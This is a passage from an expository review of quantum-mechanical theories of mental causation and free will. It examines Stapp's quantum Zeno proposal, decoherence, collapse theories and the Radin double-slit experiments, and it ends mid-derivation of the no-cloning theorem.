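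The electron can be in any of three neighbouring wells, A, B and C, and can tunnel from each to the next. If it starts in A and nothing disturbs it, it travels to C and back. In units in which the one-way trip takes a time π, the probabilities are

$$p_A = \tfrac14(1+\cos t)^2 \qquad p_B = \tfrac12\sin^2 t \qquad p_C = \tfrac14(1-\cos t)^2$$

The first simulations had no decoherence, and the mind asked which well the electron was in at intervals of π/8. The electron then had a 7.5 percent chance of leaving A in each interval. In the run Georgiev shows, it stayed in A for 19 intervals before jumping to B. More frequent questions would have kept it in A longer, as Stapp's theory requires.

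Georgiev then added an environment that responds to the electron's energy and not to its position. The states of definite energy are

$$|E_{\pm}\rangle = \tfrac12|A\rangle \mp \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}|B\rangle + \tfrac12|C\rangle \qquad |E_0\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(|A\rangle - |C\rangle\right)$$

An electron in A is a superposition of all three, with probabilities of 1/4 for *E*₊, 1/4 for *E*₋ and 1/2 for *E*₀. After one decoherence time, the environment has destroyed the coherence between them. The mind's next question then finds an electron from *E*₊ or *E*₋ in A, B or C with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. It finds an electron from *E*₀ in A or C with equal probability, and never in B. Together these give

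$$p_A = \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac38 \qquad p_B = \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot 0 = \tfrac14 \qquad p_C = \tfrac38$$

The mind in this simulation asks its questions infinitely often, but the electron has a 5/8 chance of being somewhere else after each decoherence time. It jumps at random among the wells, behaviour physicists call a "random telegraph". If the pattern that raises the woman's arm depended on an electron staying in A, no amount of effort would keep it there.

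After two decoherence times the probabilities are 34, 31 and 34 percent, and each approaches 1/3. The published paper gives the limit as 1/2 for each well, which must be a slip, since three probabilities of 1/2 add up to 1.5. Georgiev's own general formula, 1/*n* for *n* states, gives 1/3. He also puts the chance of finding the electron in A every time over 24 decoherence times at about 10⁻¹¹, using 1/3 for each step. The correct factor of 3/8 gives 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is still negligible.

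### The entropy theorem

To show that the result does not depend on having only three wells, Georgiev proved a theorem about von Neumann entropy, a measure of how mixed a quantum state is:

$$S = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

The numbers λ are the diagonal entries of the density matrix in the basis where it has no off-diagonal entries. The entropy is 0 for an equal superposition and ln 2, or about 0.69, for the coin-toss mixture. The theorem is that posing a question cannot lower the entropy if one averages over the possible answers.

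The proof removes the off-diagonal entries one alternative at a time. Reversing the sign of one alternative is a unitary change, so it leaves the entropy as it was. Averaging the original matrix with the reversed one eliminates that alternative's off-diagonal entries, and an average of two states is at least as mixed as the states themselves are on average. For the equal superposition, one step is enough:

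$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & -1/2 \\ -1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Georgiev concludes that because decoherence raises the brain's entropy and the mind's questions cannot lower it, asking questions can only speed up the loss of the state the mind wants to keep, so the mind would do best not to ask any.

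The theorem is correct, but it does not support that conclusion by itself, because entropy does not fall in a successful Zeno effect either. When a hundred questions hold the isolated two-state system in |0⟩, they raise its entropy from 0 to about 0.11. Without them, its entropy would stay at 0 and the system would end up in |1⟩. The mind fails in the simulation because its question concerns position, whereas the environment responds to energy. In that case the questions do make things slightly worse, because they reduce the decohered electron's chance of being in A from 3/8, where it would otherwise stay, to 1/3.

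### Stapp's three replies

Georgiev had proved a simpler version of the theorem in an earlier paper, using the polarisation of a single photon. He had argued that if the mind could overcome decoherence in the brain, it should also be able to influence nearby measuring devices. Georgiev reports that Stapp accepted the proof but made three replies.

Stapp objected that a photon with two states is too simple to represent a brain. This objection doesn't apply to the general theorem, which holds for any number of states.

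Stapp also objected that Georgiev had left out the collapse that follows each question. Georgiev replies that averaging over all the collapses gives the same density matrix as leaving them out, and he compares Stapp to someone who recommends lottery tickets because every jackpot winner is rich. This is a good reply if the mind asks the same questions whatever the answers are, but a mind that reacts to the answers can do better. Suppose the two-state system starts as a coin-toss mixture, and the mind wants it in |0⟩. The mind asks once. If the answer is |0⟩, it starts rapid questioning immediately. If the answer is |1⟩, it first waits until the system has evolved into |0⟩. The system nearly always ends up in |0⟩, and its entropy falls almost to zero even after averaging. The theorem does not cover this strategy, which Stapp's theory permits because effort controls the timing. The strategy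 would not work for the electron in the three wells, though, because the environment would scatter it again within about one decoherence time.

Stapp's remaining reply was that the mind does not have to slow decoherence to produce a Zeno effect. This is true when the mind and the environment distinguish the same alternatives, but then the mind contributes almost nothing.

### Competing with the environment

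Georgiev let the environment respond to energy because Stapp had claimed that decoherence does not weaken the effect. In a cell, however, the surrounding water and ions respond mostly to a charged particle's position. Georgiev points out that Stapp's own illustrations also show decoherence acting on position. Such an environment keeps removing the off-diagonal entries between the wells, and this alone slows the electron's tunnelling. Stapp was right when he wrote that the Zeno effect "is itself a decoherence effect", so the environment can produce it without a mind.

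If the environment destroys the coherence between "yes" and "no" at a rate Γ much faster than tunnelling, the system leaks out of "yes" at a rate of 2*V*²/Γ. The mind's questions, asked at intervals *d* much longer than the decoherence time 1/Γ, reduce this leakage by a fraction of only about 1/(Γ*d*). With a decoherence time of 10⁻¹³ seconds, the longest of Tegmark's estimates, and fifty questions per second, the reduction is five parts in a trillion. To halve the leakage, the mind would have to ask about six trillion questions per second.

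If the environment distinguishes different alternatives from those in the mind's question, it pushes the system out of "yes" directly. Whether rapid questions can prevent this depends on the environment's memory time, the period over which one disturbance remains correlated with the next. When the interval *d* between questions is shorter than the memory time, the disturbances add up as amplitudes, so the leakage per interval grows with *d*² and faster questions suppress it. When *d* is longer, the disturbances are independent and the leakage per interval grows in proportion to *d*, so the total is the same however often the mind asks.

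In Georgiev's simulation, decoherence happens in instantaneous steps that no question can interrupt, which makes it an extreme case. But gradual decoherence without memory leads to the same result. The electron would stay in A for an average of 1.6 decoherence times, even under continuous questioning.

In *On the Work of Henry P. Stapp*, Donald puts the timescale of molecular vibrations in the brain at picoseconds (10⁻¹² seconds). If the memory of molecular disturbances lasts about that long, the mind would need to ask more than a trillion questions per second to affect them. A nerve cell fires at most about a thousand times per second. Some disturbances last longer, such as slow drifts in voltage, and questions at the rate of nerve impulses might counteract those, but they would not affect the molecular collisions happening at the same time. Georgiev leaves open the possibility that part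 of the brain lies in a decoherence-free subspace, but Stapp designed his theory not to need one.

### Holding a brain wave steady

In 2008 Stapp proposed a more specific model, based on evidence that conscious experiences accompany synchronised electrical oscillations in separate parts of the brain. In this model, each template for action is an oscillation of the electromagnetic field, and the mind asks whether the field is in one particular compact wave packet. Stapp argues that heat and decoherence hardly affect such an oscillation, just as they hardly affect the pendulum of a grandfather clock.

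Stapp's question requires far greater precision than the everyday steadiness of a pendulum. By his formula, two wave packets separated by a distance *D* overlap by $e^{-D^2/2}$, where a distance of 1 is roughly the width of a packet. At a distance of 5, the chance of a "yes" is four in a million. An oscillation of 40 cycles per second with the average thermal energy at body temperature has an amplitude of nearly 600,000 on this scale. (Stapp gives 10⁷ in this paper and 10¹⁵ in its companion.) Thermal noise can therefore move the oscillation hundreds of thousands of widths away from the state the mind is asking about.

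Even a small disturbance would require a very high rate of questions. If something changes the amplitude by 1 percent during one cycle, which lasts a fortieth of a second, the wave packet moves by about 6,000 times its own width. Keeping the total chance of a "no" to 10 percent would take about 180 million questions in that cycle. With one question per cycle, the answer would practically always be "no".

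A less precise question would be more likely to get a "yes". In 2000 Stapp suggested that *P* might cover a band of similar oscillations. But an oscillation well inside the band would get a "yes" whether or not the mind had asked before, so the questions would make a difference only for oscillations near the edge.

De Barros criticises a version of the model that concerns the magnetic field of a minicolumn, a small column of nerve cells in the cortex. This field is weak enough for a quantum description to make sense, but the electric field in the same tissue carries billions of times more energy and behaves classically. Stapp would have to explain how strengthening the magnetic field, even tenfold, could affect what the nerve cells do.

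### Waiting for the right answer

One of Bourget's objections would apply even if decoherence did not exist. In Stapp's proposal, the mind controls when the questions are asked but not the answers. Suppose the woman has decided to raise her arm, but her brain is in a state where "arm up" and "arm down" are equally likely answers. If the first answer is "down", she has to let her brain's state change before she asks again. She can speed up the questions to hold "up" only after she gets that answer.

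Bourget estimates how many questions a person can ask in time to act. Stapp links each collapse to a conscious experience, and people can distinguish two simple experiences only if they are at least 20 to 50 milliseconds apart. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet found that people feel an urge to move about 200 milliseconds before their muscles contract, and after his corrections, they have about 100 milliseconds to consciously affect the outcome. That allows between two and five questions. The chance that every answer is wrong is (1/2)², or 25 percent, with two questions and (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent, with five. Healthy people would therefore often fail to do something as simple as lifting a finger, with no conflicting desire to explain it, but they don't experience this.

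The exact percentages depend on Libet's disputed timings and on the assumption of equal chances. If the woman's brain already favoured "up" by 99 to 1, she would rarely fail, but ordinary brain activity would then explain nearly all of her success. Stapp could also allow questions that come too fast for her to experience separately, but he would then have to give up the idea that each question is a conscious act of attention.

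A related difficulty is that the brain's state must waver when questions come at one rate and stay fixed when they come slightly faster. Bourget thinks this would require very peculiar dynamics, and the two-state system shows why. If questions 50 milliseconds apart give random answers, each question 20 milliseconds after the last still carries about a 10 percent chance of losing the state. At that rate, the mind would hold the state for a full second less than 1 percent of the time.

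Bourget's main objection is that Stapp's account of free will conflicts with his account of consciousness. In the latter, the content of each experience corresponds to a brain state produced by a collapse, so conscious effort, which is an experience, should correspond to a brain state too. But if effort determines when the questions come, a physicist who knew the brain states could in principle predict the timing without mentioning the mind. The will would then be superfluous in the same sense that Stapp thinks it is in classical physics. Stapp could reply that effort, unlike other experiences, has no counterpart in the brain, but then it would be hard to explain why tiredness and alcohol affect it.

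### What chooses the question?

A measurement needs equipment. To find out whether an electron's spin is up or down, an experimenter has to put a suitably shaped magnet in its path, and measuring a different direction means turning the magnet. De Barros argues that this makes Stapp's theory circular. To choose a question, the mind would have to arrange some matter in the brain to measure one thing rather than another, but the theory is supposed to explain how the mind can affect matter. Donald similarly argues that the Zeno effect occurs only in carefully prepared circumstances, so Stapp needs to say what apparatus has evolved in the brain.

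De Barros reports a solution suggested by Kathryn Laskey. The brain could contain an apparatus that runs through a series of questions in a fixed cycle, and the mind would choose only when to observe it. The mind could draw the system into a new state by observing during the right part of the cycle. This removes the circularity about *P*, and de Barros notes that such a cycle could in principle be detected. But an apparatus that constantly measures the system already removes the off-diagonal entries, whether or not a mind observes the result, so the cycle would move the system by itself. The mind's observation would matter only if the apparatus left no record of the system's state until the mind looked, which is unlikely in warm tissue.

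In Stapp's 2000 versions, the brain itself selects the question, which is whether the most probable experience will occur. This rule favours vague experiences over specific ones. "I am moving" can never be less probable than "I am raising my right arm", because raising an arm is a way of moving. The rule therefore needs a list of permitted questions, none of which includes another. Stapp later suggested that people learn by trial and error which pattern of brain activity goes with which intention. This learning might supply the list, but he acknowledges that it works only if mental effort already has physical effects.

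The mind is then left with only the timing to decide. Stapp stresses that no known law determines it, even statistically, and concludes that the causal closure of the physical world need not hold. The version of quantum mechanics he uses does have this gap, since its equations do not specify when a measurement happens. But the lack of a law is not evidence that a mind sets the timing, let alone that it does so for reasons. In 2000 Stapp declined to speculate about how a person evaluates whether to consent to a question, and called this "a project for future research". For the woman at the meeting, her support for the motion would have to make a difference through that evaluation.

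## Chance, control and the laws of quantum probability

Decoherence leaves the woman at the meeting with two alternatives, "arm up" and "arm down", that no longer interfere, but it does not select one of them. Stapp, Kauffman in his later work and many other quantum theorists of mind therefore add a collapse, whose odds follow the Born rule. In any theory of this kind, if the outcomes follow the Born rule whatever the woman wants, then whether her arm goes up looks like luck. If her wishes shift the odds, then the Born rule, which has held in every accepted laboratory test, must fail in her brain.

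In his earlier writings, Stapp held that nature answers the mind's questions at random. *Does Consciousness-Collapse Quantum Mechanics Facilitate Dualistic Mental Causation?* (Cucu, 2020) quotes a 2017 book in which he instead supposes that nature favours answers that serve the questioner's values.

### When the physical state fixes only the odds

Kim's exclusion argument is about physical causes that are sufficient for their effects, but a version of it also applies to chances. Suppose the complete physical state of the woman's brain just before the vote gives her arm a 0.7 chance of going up.

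1. The physical state fixes the chance of the movement at 0.7.
2. Her decision is distinct from that physical state.
3. A distinct event contributes to the movement only if it changes the movement's chance.
4. If the physical laws hold, the chance is 0.7 with the decision or without it.
5. Her decision therefore contributes nothing to the movement.

Replacing determinism with chance does not help her, and the same replies are available as before. Identity theorists reject step 2. Others can reject step 3 using Melnyk's whiskey example. Once the amount of alcohol is fixed, the chance of tipsiness does not depend on whether the alcohol came in whiskey, yet the whiskey still made him tipsy.

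A dualist might answer that the mind decides each case without changing the odds. Suppose the woman votes 100 times, always with her brain in the same physical state. By the Born rule, her arm should go up about 70 times, give or take five. If her reasons depend wholly on her brain, they are the same on all 100 occasions, so they cannot explain why she raises her arm on some and not on others. If her reasons can vary independently of her brain, they could match the Born rule only by coincidence. They might, for example, favour the motion on 85 occasions. Then either she acts against her reasons about 15 times, or her arm goes up 85 times, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such series.

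The luck objection applies even if the decision is a brain state. Imagine 100 women with the same brain state, character and reasons. About 70 raise their arms and 30 do not. Nothing about any of the women explains why she is in one group and not the other, so it is hard to see how the difference could be under her control.

### Kauffman's lawless but non-random process

Kauffman conceded in 2009 that his mechanism gives only a random will. He also thought a deterministic mind would not be free, so he looked for a process that follows no law, not even a statistical one, yet is not random.

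Kauffman's model for this is evolution. Palaeontologists think the swim bladder, which keeps a fish from sinking or rising, developed from fish lungs that had collected some water. Nobody could have listed in advance every new use a lung might evolve to have, so nobody could have given each use a probability. But the swim bladder did not spread at random, since it helped the fish that had it. Kauffman hopes something similar happens when quantum possibilities become classical facts in the brain.

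The example shows that biologists cannot predict new functions, but the births, deaths and mutations involved could still have obeyed physical laws and had physical probabilities. Natural selection makes the process non-random, and it works by ordinary causes. A brain could copy this method by producing ideas at random and keeping the one that best fits the person's reasons. The person's control would then lie in the selection, which a classical network of nerve cells could carry out.

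Kauffman tried to show that decoherence itself is lawless by using Popper's argument about distant events, which establishes only a limit on what one observer can know. He also argued that if a molecule emits two entangled particles, their detection far away is instantly correlated with the molecule and may affect how it decoheres.

Quantum mechanics rules out any such effect on the molecule's statistics. Take two electrons in an equal superposition of "both up" and "both down", one near the molecule and the other at the distant detector. A vertical measurement on the distant electron leaves the near one "up" or "down" with equal probability. A sideways measurement leaves it "right" or "left" with equal probability. Averaged over the results, the near electron's density matrix is the same in both cases:

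$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/2\\1/2&1/2\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1/2&-1/2\\-1/2&1/2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&0\\0&1/2\end{pmatrix}$$

The odds at the molecule are also the same if nobody measures the distant electron. Under the no-signalling theorem, nothing done to one half of an entangled pair changes the statistics of the other half. The distant detection can be correlated with what happens at the molecule, but it cannot alter the odds there. Kauffman proposed checking whether signs of lawlessness increase with the speed at which two detectors move apart, and the theorem implies that they will not.

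Kauffman also cites the free will theorem of the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen. According to the theorem, if experimenters' choices of measurement are not a function of the past, neither are the responses of certain entangled particles. But the frequencies of those responses still obey the Born rule. The theorem therefore supports the indeterminism in single events that Kauffman already had, but not the failure of statistical law that he wanted.

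Finally, he suggests two ways intentions could affect what happens. They might shape the surroundings of a quantum system so that some decohered states resist returning to coherence better than others, in a kind of natural selection among non-living states. Or, since nobody knows in detail how decoherence happened, the resulting probabilities might be "sharply peaked over a few alternatives" that suit the mind. In the first suggestion, intentions work through ordinary physical surroundings. The second conflicts with the fact that decoherence leaves the diagonal of the density matrix unchanged, whether or not anyone knows its values. An intention could raise the chance of "arm up" only by changing the quantum state beforehand through ordinary interactions, or by breaking the Born rule.

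### Whether an undetermined choice can be under control

The philosopher Robert Kane accepts that chance decides some choices but denies that this makes them mere luck. His main statement of the view is *The Significance of Free Will* (1996). In his best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants both to stop and help and to get to her meeting. Kane supposes that she makes two efforts of will at once, one towards each choice, and that the conflict causes chaotic activity in her brain. This activity magnifies tiny quantum uncertainties, so it is undetermined which effort will succeed.

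Whichever effort succeeds, she has done something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts as her own. Kane compares her to a man who swings his arm down on a glass table. Chance events in his arm may make the blow too weak, but if the glass breaks, he is responsible for breaking it. Chance likewise hinders each of her efforts but is not their source. Kane needs chance to play this role only occasionally, in the difficult choices that form a person's character. Later actions can follow from that character and still be the person's own.

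Kane's theory keeps the Born rule and needs no mind outside the brain, so it avoids the second half of the dilemma. It also explains why neither outcome would be an accident like a twitch. But it doesn't explain why one effort wins. If the effort to help has a 0.7 chance of success, about 30 out of 100 identical women will walk on, even though they tried just as hard to help as the women who stayed. Kane can say that each woman is responsible for what she did, but not that her effort settled whether she helped or walked on.

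There is also a physical objection. Cucu cites an estimate that thermal fluctuations in cells are about a billion times stronger than quantum ones, so a brain that magnified quantum events would magnify thermal noise as well. This is less of a problem for Kane, who needs only something undetermined to make the difference in a decision. Molecular collisions magnify quantum uncertainty, so thermal noise may be undetermined too. The objection is more serious for a theory in which the mind steers particular quantum events, because thermal noise would drown out the mind's signal.

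Compatibilists think that control does not require undetermined choices, so looking for them is a mistake. On their view, the woman at the meeting controls her arm if its movement depends in the right way on her reasons. Suppose her brain gives "arm up" a chance of 0.99 when she supports the motion and 0.01 when she opposes it. She then has nearly complete control, and removing the remaining chance would improve it. If the chance is 0.7 in both cases, she has no control. In the first case, her reasons shift the odds by affecting the state of her brain, and the Born rule still holds.

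The main opposing argument is that if determinism is true, her vote follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world before her birth, and neither was up to her. Compatibilists reply that "could have done otherwise" means only that she would have voted differently if she had wanted to, or that responsibility does not require alternatives at all, as Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969. In cases like his, a neurosurgeon stands ready to make her vote yes if she shows any sign of voting no. She votes yes for her own reasons, and the surgeon never acts. She seems responsible, although she could not have voted no. Cucu thinks such arguments against the need for alternatives fail.

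Compatibilism resolves the worry about determinism, but not Kim's worry. The agent's reasons must still be identical with something in her brain, or closely enough related to it to share its effects. If they are, a classical brain could also give her control, and neither decoherence nor collapse has a special role. Kauffman acknowledges that the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a leading compatibilist, would see no need for a quantum account. The best case for a quantum theory therefore depends on rejecting compatibilism, which brings back the luck objection.

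### Choice as the collapse of a conscious quantum state

Georgiev, the critic of Stapp's Zeno argument, defends his own quantum theory in *Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world*. He identifies the conscious mind with the quantum state of the brain, and a choice with the collapse of that state to one outcome. The brain that neuroscientists observe is a record of such outcomes. Since the mind is a physical state, it affects later physical states as any quantum state does, so the exclusion argument fails at step 2.

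Georgiev answers the luck objection by arguing that free choices look random from outside. Suppose Alice and Bob each make 100 unbiased choices between 0 and 1. Each sees the other's sequence as random but knows their own as a series of choices. In his view, statistical tests cannot distinguish between the two descriptions, and what matters is whether the source of the randomness lies inside the agent.

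This shows that random-looking behaviour is compatible with choice, but not that a collapse is a choice. Georgiev notes that the mathematics has no "placeholder for indicating the agent that makes the choices". A radioactive atom also contains the source of its own randomness, and Georgiev accepts the consequence that all quantum states consist of experience. But a voter has a kind of control that an atom lacks, so containing the source of one's own randomness is not enough for that control.

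His measure of free will brings out the problem. It is the average information, in bits, that an outside observer gains by learning what the agent chose:

$$F = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An agent with an even chance of either choice has 1 bit of free will per choice. The woman with a 0.7 chance of raising her arm has 0.88 bits. If she supports the motion so firmly that the chance is 0.99, she has 0.08 bits, and if she is certain to vote for it she has none. According to Georgiev, rewards change the proteins in nerve cells so that the rewarded choice becomes more probable, and the agent's free will shrinks as her knowledge grows. The formula measures unpredictability. On the compatibilist's measure, the same learning gives the agent more control, because her choices depend more closely on her reasons.

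Decoherence also makes it difficult for Georgiev to confine a mind to a brain. To prevent every collection of particles from having a mind, Georgiev attributes one only to a system with a complete quantum state of its own that does not divide into independent parts. Parts of an entangled system have no such state, so they have no minds. But decoherence entangles the brain with its surroundings almost at once. By this rule, the mind would then belong to the brain together with the air and light around it. Georgiev relies on collapses to separate them again, and these would have to happen as fast as decoherence for the woman's mind to stay confined to her brain.

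### Consciousness as the cause of collapse

Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, develop the older idea that consciousness causes collapse. They note that physicists usually reject this idea because it leads to dualism, while philosophers usually reject dualism because physics leaves no gap for a nonphysical mind to fill. But collapse seems to be such a gap, so neither objection counts against holding both views together. The idea also doesn't require dualism, because if consciousness is a complex physical property, that property could trigger collapse under a basic law. Chalmers and McQueen explore the idea without endorsing it, and both have considerable sympathy for many-worlds views.

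In Stapp's theory, the collapse applies to whatever a person is consciously observing. Chalmers and McQueen focus instead on theories in which it always applies to the same thing, either consciousness or its physical basis, which resists superposition. In the simplest version, consciousness is never in a superposition. When a brain is about to enter a superposition of two experiences, it immediately collapses to one of them.

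The quantum Zeno effect refutes this version. If consciousness can never be in a superposition, it is in effect being measured continuously, which prevents it from ever changing. For example, a sleeping person could never wake up, and an undecided voter could never decide. *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (2018) raises the same problem.

Cucu proposes that consciousness could still jump from one definite state to another when its physical basis interacts with other systems. In his example, a particle in a superposition becomes entangled with the conscious system, which then collapses to one of two states. But interactions take time. Just after this one begins, the amplitude for a new conscious state is tiny, and continuous collapse would remove it before it could grow. The proposal works only if there are pauses between collapses or if the Schrödinger equation fails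 for conscious systems.

Chalmers and McQueen let consciousness enter superpositions briefly. They combine a theory in which collapse is gradual and random with integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how much information a system holds as a whole, beyond what its parts hold. Superpositions of different conscious states are then possible but unstable, and experience can change.

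*Collapse and Measures of Consciousness* (2020) examines whether a single number for the amount of consciousness could set the rate of collapse. This is a problem because the woman may be just as conscious when deciding to vote yes as when deciding to vote no. The number would then be the same for both decisions, and a superposition of them would not collapse. In a real brain, though, the two amounts would hardly ever be exactly equal. A theory can also avoid the problem by making collapse depend on what the experiences are like as well as on the amount of consciousness.

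Cucu objects that nobody ever experiences a superposed consciousness, even briefly. But the woman's report of a definite experience is no evidence that the superposition never occurred. The Schrödinger equation is linear, so if she would report a definite experience in the "yes" state and also in the "no" state, she would report one in a superposition of the two.

The theory is testable in principle. It would gain support if a quantum computer in a superposition of states with different amounts of integrated information lost its interference faster than its surroundings could cause. Chalmers and McQueen think that progress in quantum computing may already rule out some simple versions of the theory.

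The theory supports conscious agency less than its name suggests, because consciousness makes a collapse happen but the Born rule still sets the odds. A collapse can change later probabilities by removing interference, as decoherence did in the two-state example. In the brain, however, decoherence has normally removed the interference already, so the collapse changes neither the woman's 0.7 chance of raising her arm nor any later probability. Her consciousness would explain why there is one outcome, but not why that outcome is "up".

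### The price of letting the mind choose the outcome

A dualist can go further and claim that the mind picks the outcome. Cucu, who is himself sympathetic to dualism, argues that quantum mechanics makes this harder. Suppose a collapse has four equally probable outcomes. The Born rule gives each a 25 percent chance, so a mind that brought about the outcome it wanted 40 percent of the time would violate the rule. If several outcomes lead to the same action, that action is more probable but still not certain. A person who tried to raise an arm might sometimes stamp a foot instead.

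Biased outcomes would also disturb the conservation of energy. A particle in an equal superposition of having 1 and 3 units of energy collapses to one or the other, so on one common understanding energy is conserved only on average, at 2 units per particle. A mind that chose the higher energy 70 percent of the time would raise the average to 2.4. Cucu does not think this rules out the view, because physicists take seriously the theory of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, which does not conserve energy exactly either. But those theorists can treat their collapses as following a basic statistical law, an option not open to a dualist who wants the mind to be independent.

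Some dualists hope that quantum uncertainty could conceal the mind's interventions. Cucu cites David Wilson's calculation that it could conceal the breaking of one hydrogen bond for only about three femtoseconds. Ions take far longer to pass through a channel in a nerve cell.

Entanglement creates another problem for a mind that biases quantum outcomes. Suppose that one electron of the "both up" and "both down" pair is in the woman's brain and the other is in a distant laboratory. If she could make hers come out "up" 70 percent of the time, the laboratory's electron would do the same at once. With a few hundred pairs, she could send a message faster than light. The no-signalling theorem rules this out only if the Born rule holds, so a mind that broke the rule would conflict with relativity. Decoherence entangles the brain with countless particles outside it, so the problem extends beyond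 specially prepared pairs, though in practice nobody could read a message spread over so many particles.

Cucu also asks what the mind would contribute. To make the theory precise, a dualist must say which physical property of the brain accompanies consciousness and triggers collapse. But if a separate mind merely follows that property, the property alone causes the collapse. If the mind acts independently of it, the theory again merely asserts that minds collapse quantum states. It is also unclear why minds that choose outcomes in the brain would not choose them when a physicist observes an electron. Limiting the power to actions seems arbitrary, since the mechanism is the same.

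Georgiev adds two objections to dualist theories. The first is that they do not explain why Alice's mind can act on her own brain but not on Bob's. The second is that a mind that selects brain states ought to know which ones it is selecting, yet people who decide to move a hand have no idea which ion channels must open. A dualist could reply that the mind selects only the action, as a driver turns a wheel without knowing how the steering works. But a steering column connects the wheel to the tyres, and the dualist has no equivalent mechanism connecting the chosen action to the brain states that produce it.

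### Experiments on minds and quantum outcomes

If minds can bias quantum events, experiments might detect it. In *Quantum aspects of the brain-mind relationship*, Kauffman and Radin (2022) argue that empirical evidence supports an active role for the mind in the physical world. Dean Radin, of the Institute of Noetic Sciences in California, has led the best-known of these experiments. A camera records the light from a double-slit apparatus while participants alternately direct their attention towards the apparatus and relax. His group reported that attention reduced the intensity of the interference pattern by about 0.001 percent.

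An effect that small would matter little to an agent. In the woman's brain, it would change a probability of 0.7 by 0.000007, altering about one decision in 140,000. A mind might have more influence over its own brain than over a laser, but these experiments do not test that.

One funder of the original work commissioned Radin to run a stricter test in 2012 and 2013. *False-Positive Effect in the Radin Double-Slit Experiment on Observer Consciousness* (Walleczek and von Stillfried, 2019) reports the results. The researchers fixed the analysis in advance and kept the data blinded until it was complete. They ran 250 sessions with a participant and 250 sham sessions with nobody present. Each session had 20 trials, for a total of 10,000. Each trial had two 30-second periods. In some trials the participant concentrated and then relaxed, in others the participant relaxed and then concentrated,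 and in the rest the participant did the same thing in both periods.

The light was predicted to dim when participants concentrated before relaxing, and to brighten when they relaxed first. Neither effect appeared. But in the sham sessions, which had no participants, the light dimmed significantly in the trials labelled "concentrate, then relax" (*p* = 0.021). This false effect was about 0.01 percent, ten times the size of the claimed real effect. Walleczek and von Stillfried conclude that the apparatus or the method has a hidden bias.

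Radin, Wahbeh and colleagues (2020) commented that the study made eight comparisons, so one false alarm was not surprising. At the 5 percent level, eight independent tests have about a 34 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Walleczek and von Stillfried had argued that no correction was needed, because each comparison tested its own prediction on its own data, and only two of the sham comparisons could have imitated the predicted effects. But even two tests have about a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, so the sham result is only weak evidence of a fault. In *Response* (2020), Walleczek and von Stillfried accused Radin's group of misrepresenting the method and raised the problem of forming hypotheses after seeing the results.

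The two main predictions failed whichever side of this dispute is right, but their failure does not disprove the claimed effect, which could be too small for the study to detect. If a change of 0.01 percent was only just significant, detecting one of 0.001 percent would have taken roughly a hundred times as many trials. Positive results at this sensitivity also call for caution, because a bias far too small to notice could produce them. Radin's group points to the combined significance of 28 double-slit experiments, but pooling experiments only reduces random error and does not remove a bias they share. Walleczek and von Stillfried recall the neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light in 2011, a highly significant and repeatable result caused by a small equipment fault.

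Newer studies have not settled the matter. In *Observer Influence on Quantum Interference* (Radin, 2025), 47 people experienced in focusing their attention each received a custom-made optical device. According to a summary of the paper, the preregistered predictions failed. A later exploratory analysis found that interference weakened progressively during observation (*p* ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁴), with no such change when participants were not observing or in 212 control sessions. The controls make a simple drift in the equipment less likely. But the analysis was chosen after the data came in, and its *p*-value does not account for other analyses the researchers might have tried. A new experiment that preregistered this exact analysis would be a much better test.

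In September 2026 the institute announced another experiment, which Aroa (2026) describes in *Does the Mind Shape Reality?* The experiment recorded the brightness of two spots of laser light to test whether recorded data stay undecided until someone looks at them. The institute says the experiment suggests that consciousness plays a role, possibly by acting back in time. Yet the idea that consciousness causes collapse does not by itself predict any change in the recorded brightness, because the Born rule gives the same statistics whether the collapse happens at the sensor or in the observer's mind. If looking did change those statistics, the result would count against the Born rule. Other laboratories would have to reproduce it before it could support a theory of how people move their arms.

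## Decoherence as a condition for agents to exist

Decoherence may matter to agency even if it is not something an agent does. The woman at the meeting remembers the debate, imagines what will happen if the motion passes or fails, and votes for the result she prefers. To do this she needs information that stays the same while she uses it, but using a quantum state generally changes it. Adlam and colleagues argue that a system that evolved unitarily, with neither decoherence nor collapse, could not deliberate.

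### What deliberation requires

On their definition, an agent must build a model of its surroundings, use the model to evaluate the likely results of different actions, and reliably carry out the action with the best expected result. Their example is a person deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. Getting wet is worth −10 to this person, exercise is worth +5, and the chance of rain is 0.8. Walking is then worth −5 in the rain and +5 in dry weather, so its expected value is

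$$0.8\times(-5)+0.2\times 5=-3$$

The person should take the bus if the same calculation for the bus gives more than −3.

The agent starts from the same model of the world when it calculates the result of each action. A printed forecast can be read repeatedly without changing, but simulating one action on a quantum state changes the state, so the agent no longer has the original for simulating the other action. Reversing the simulation would restore the original but erase the result. If the agent recorded the result first and the record survived, it would generally prevent the original superposition from returning. The agent therefore needs a separate copy of its model for each action it considers.

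### Why unknown quantum states cannot be copied

Suppose a machine copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ onto a blank system in the state |*R*⟩:

$$|0\rangle|R\rangle\to|0\rangle|0\rangle \qquad |1\rangle|R\rangle\to|1\rangle|1\rangle$$

Because the Schrödinger equation is linear, the machine must turn a superposition into

$$(a|0\rangle+b|1\rangle)\,|R\rangle\;\to\; a|0\rangle|0\rangle+b|1\rangle|1\rangle$$

Two true copies of the superposition would instead be

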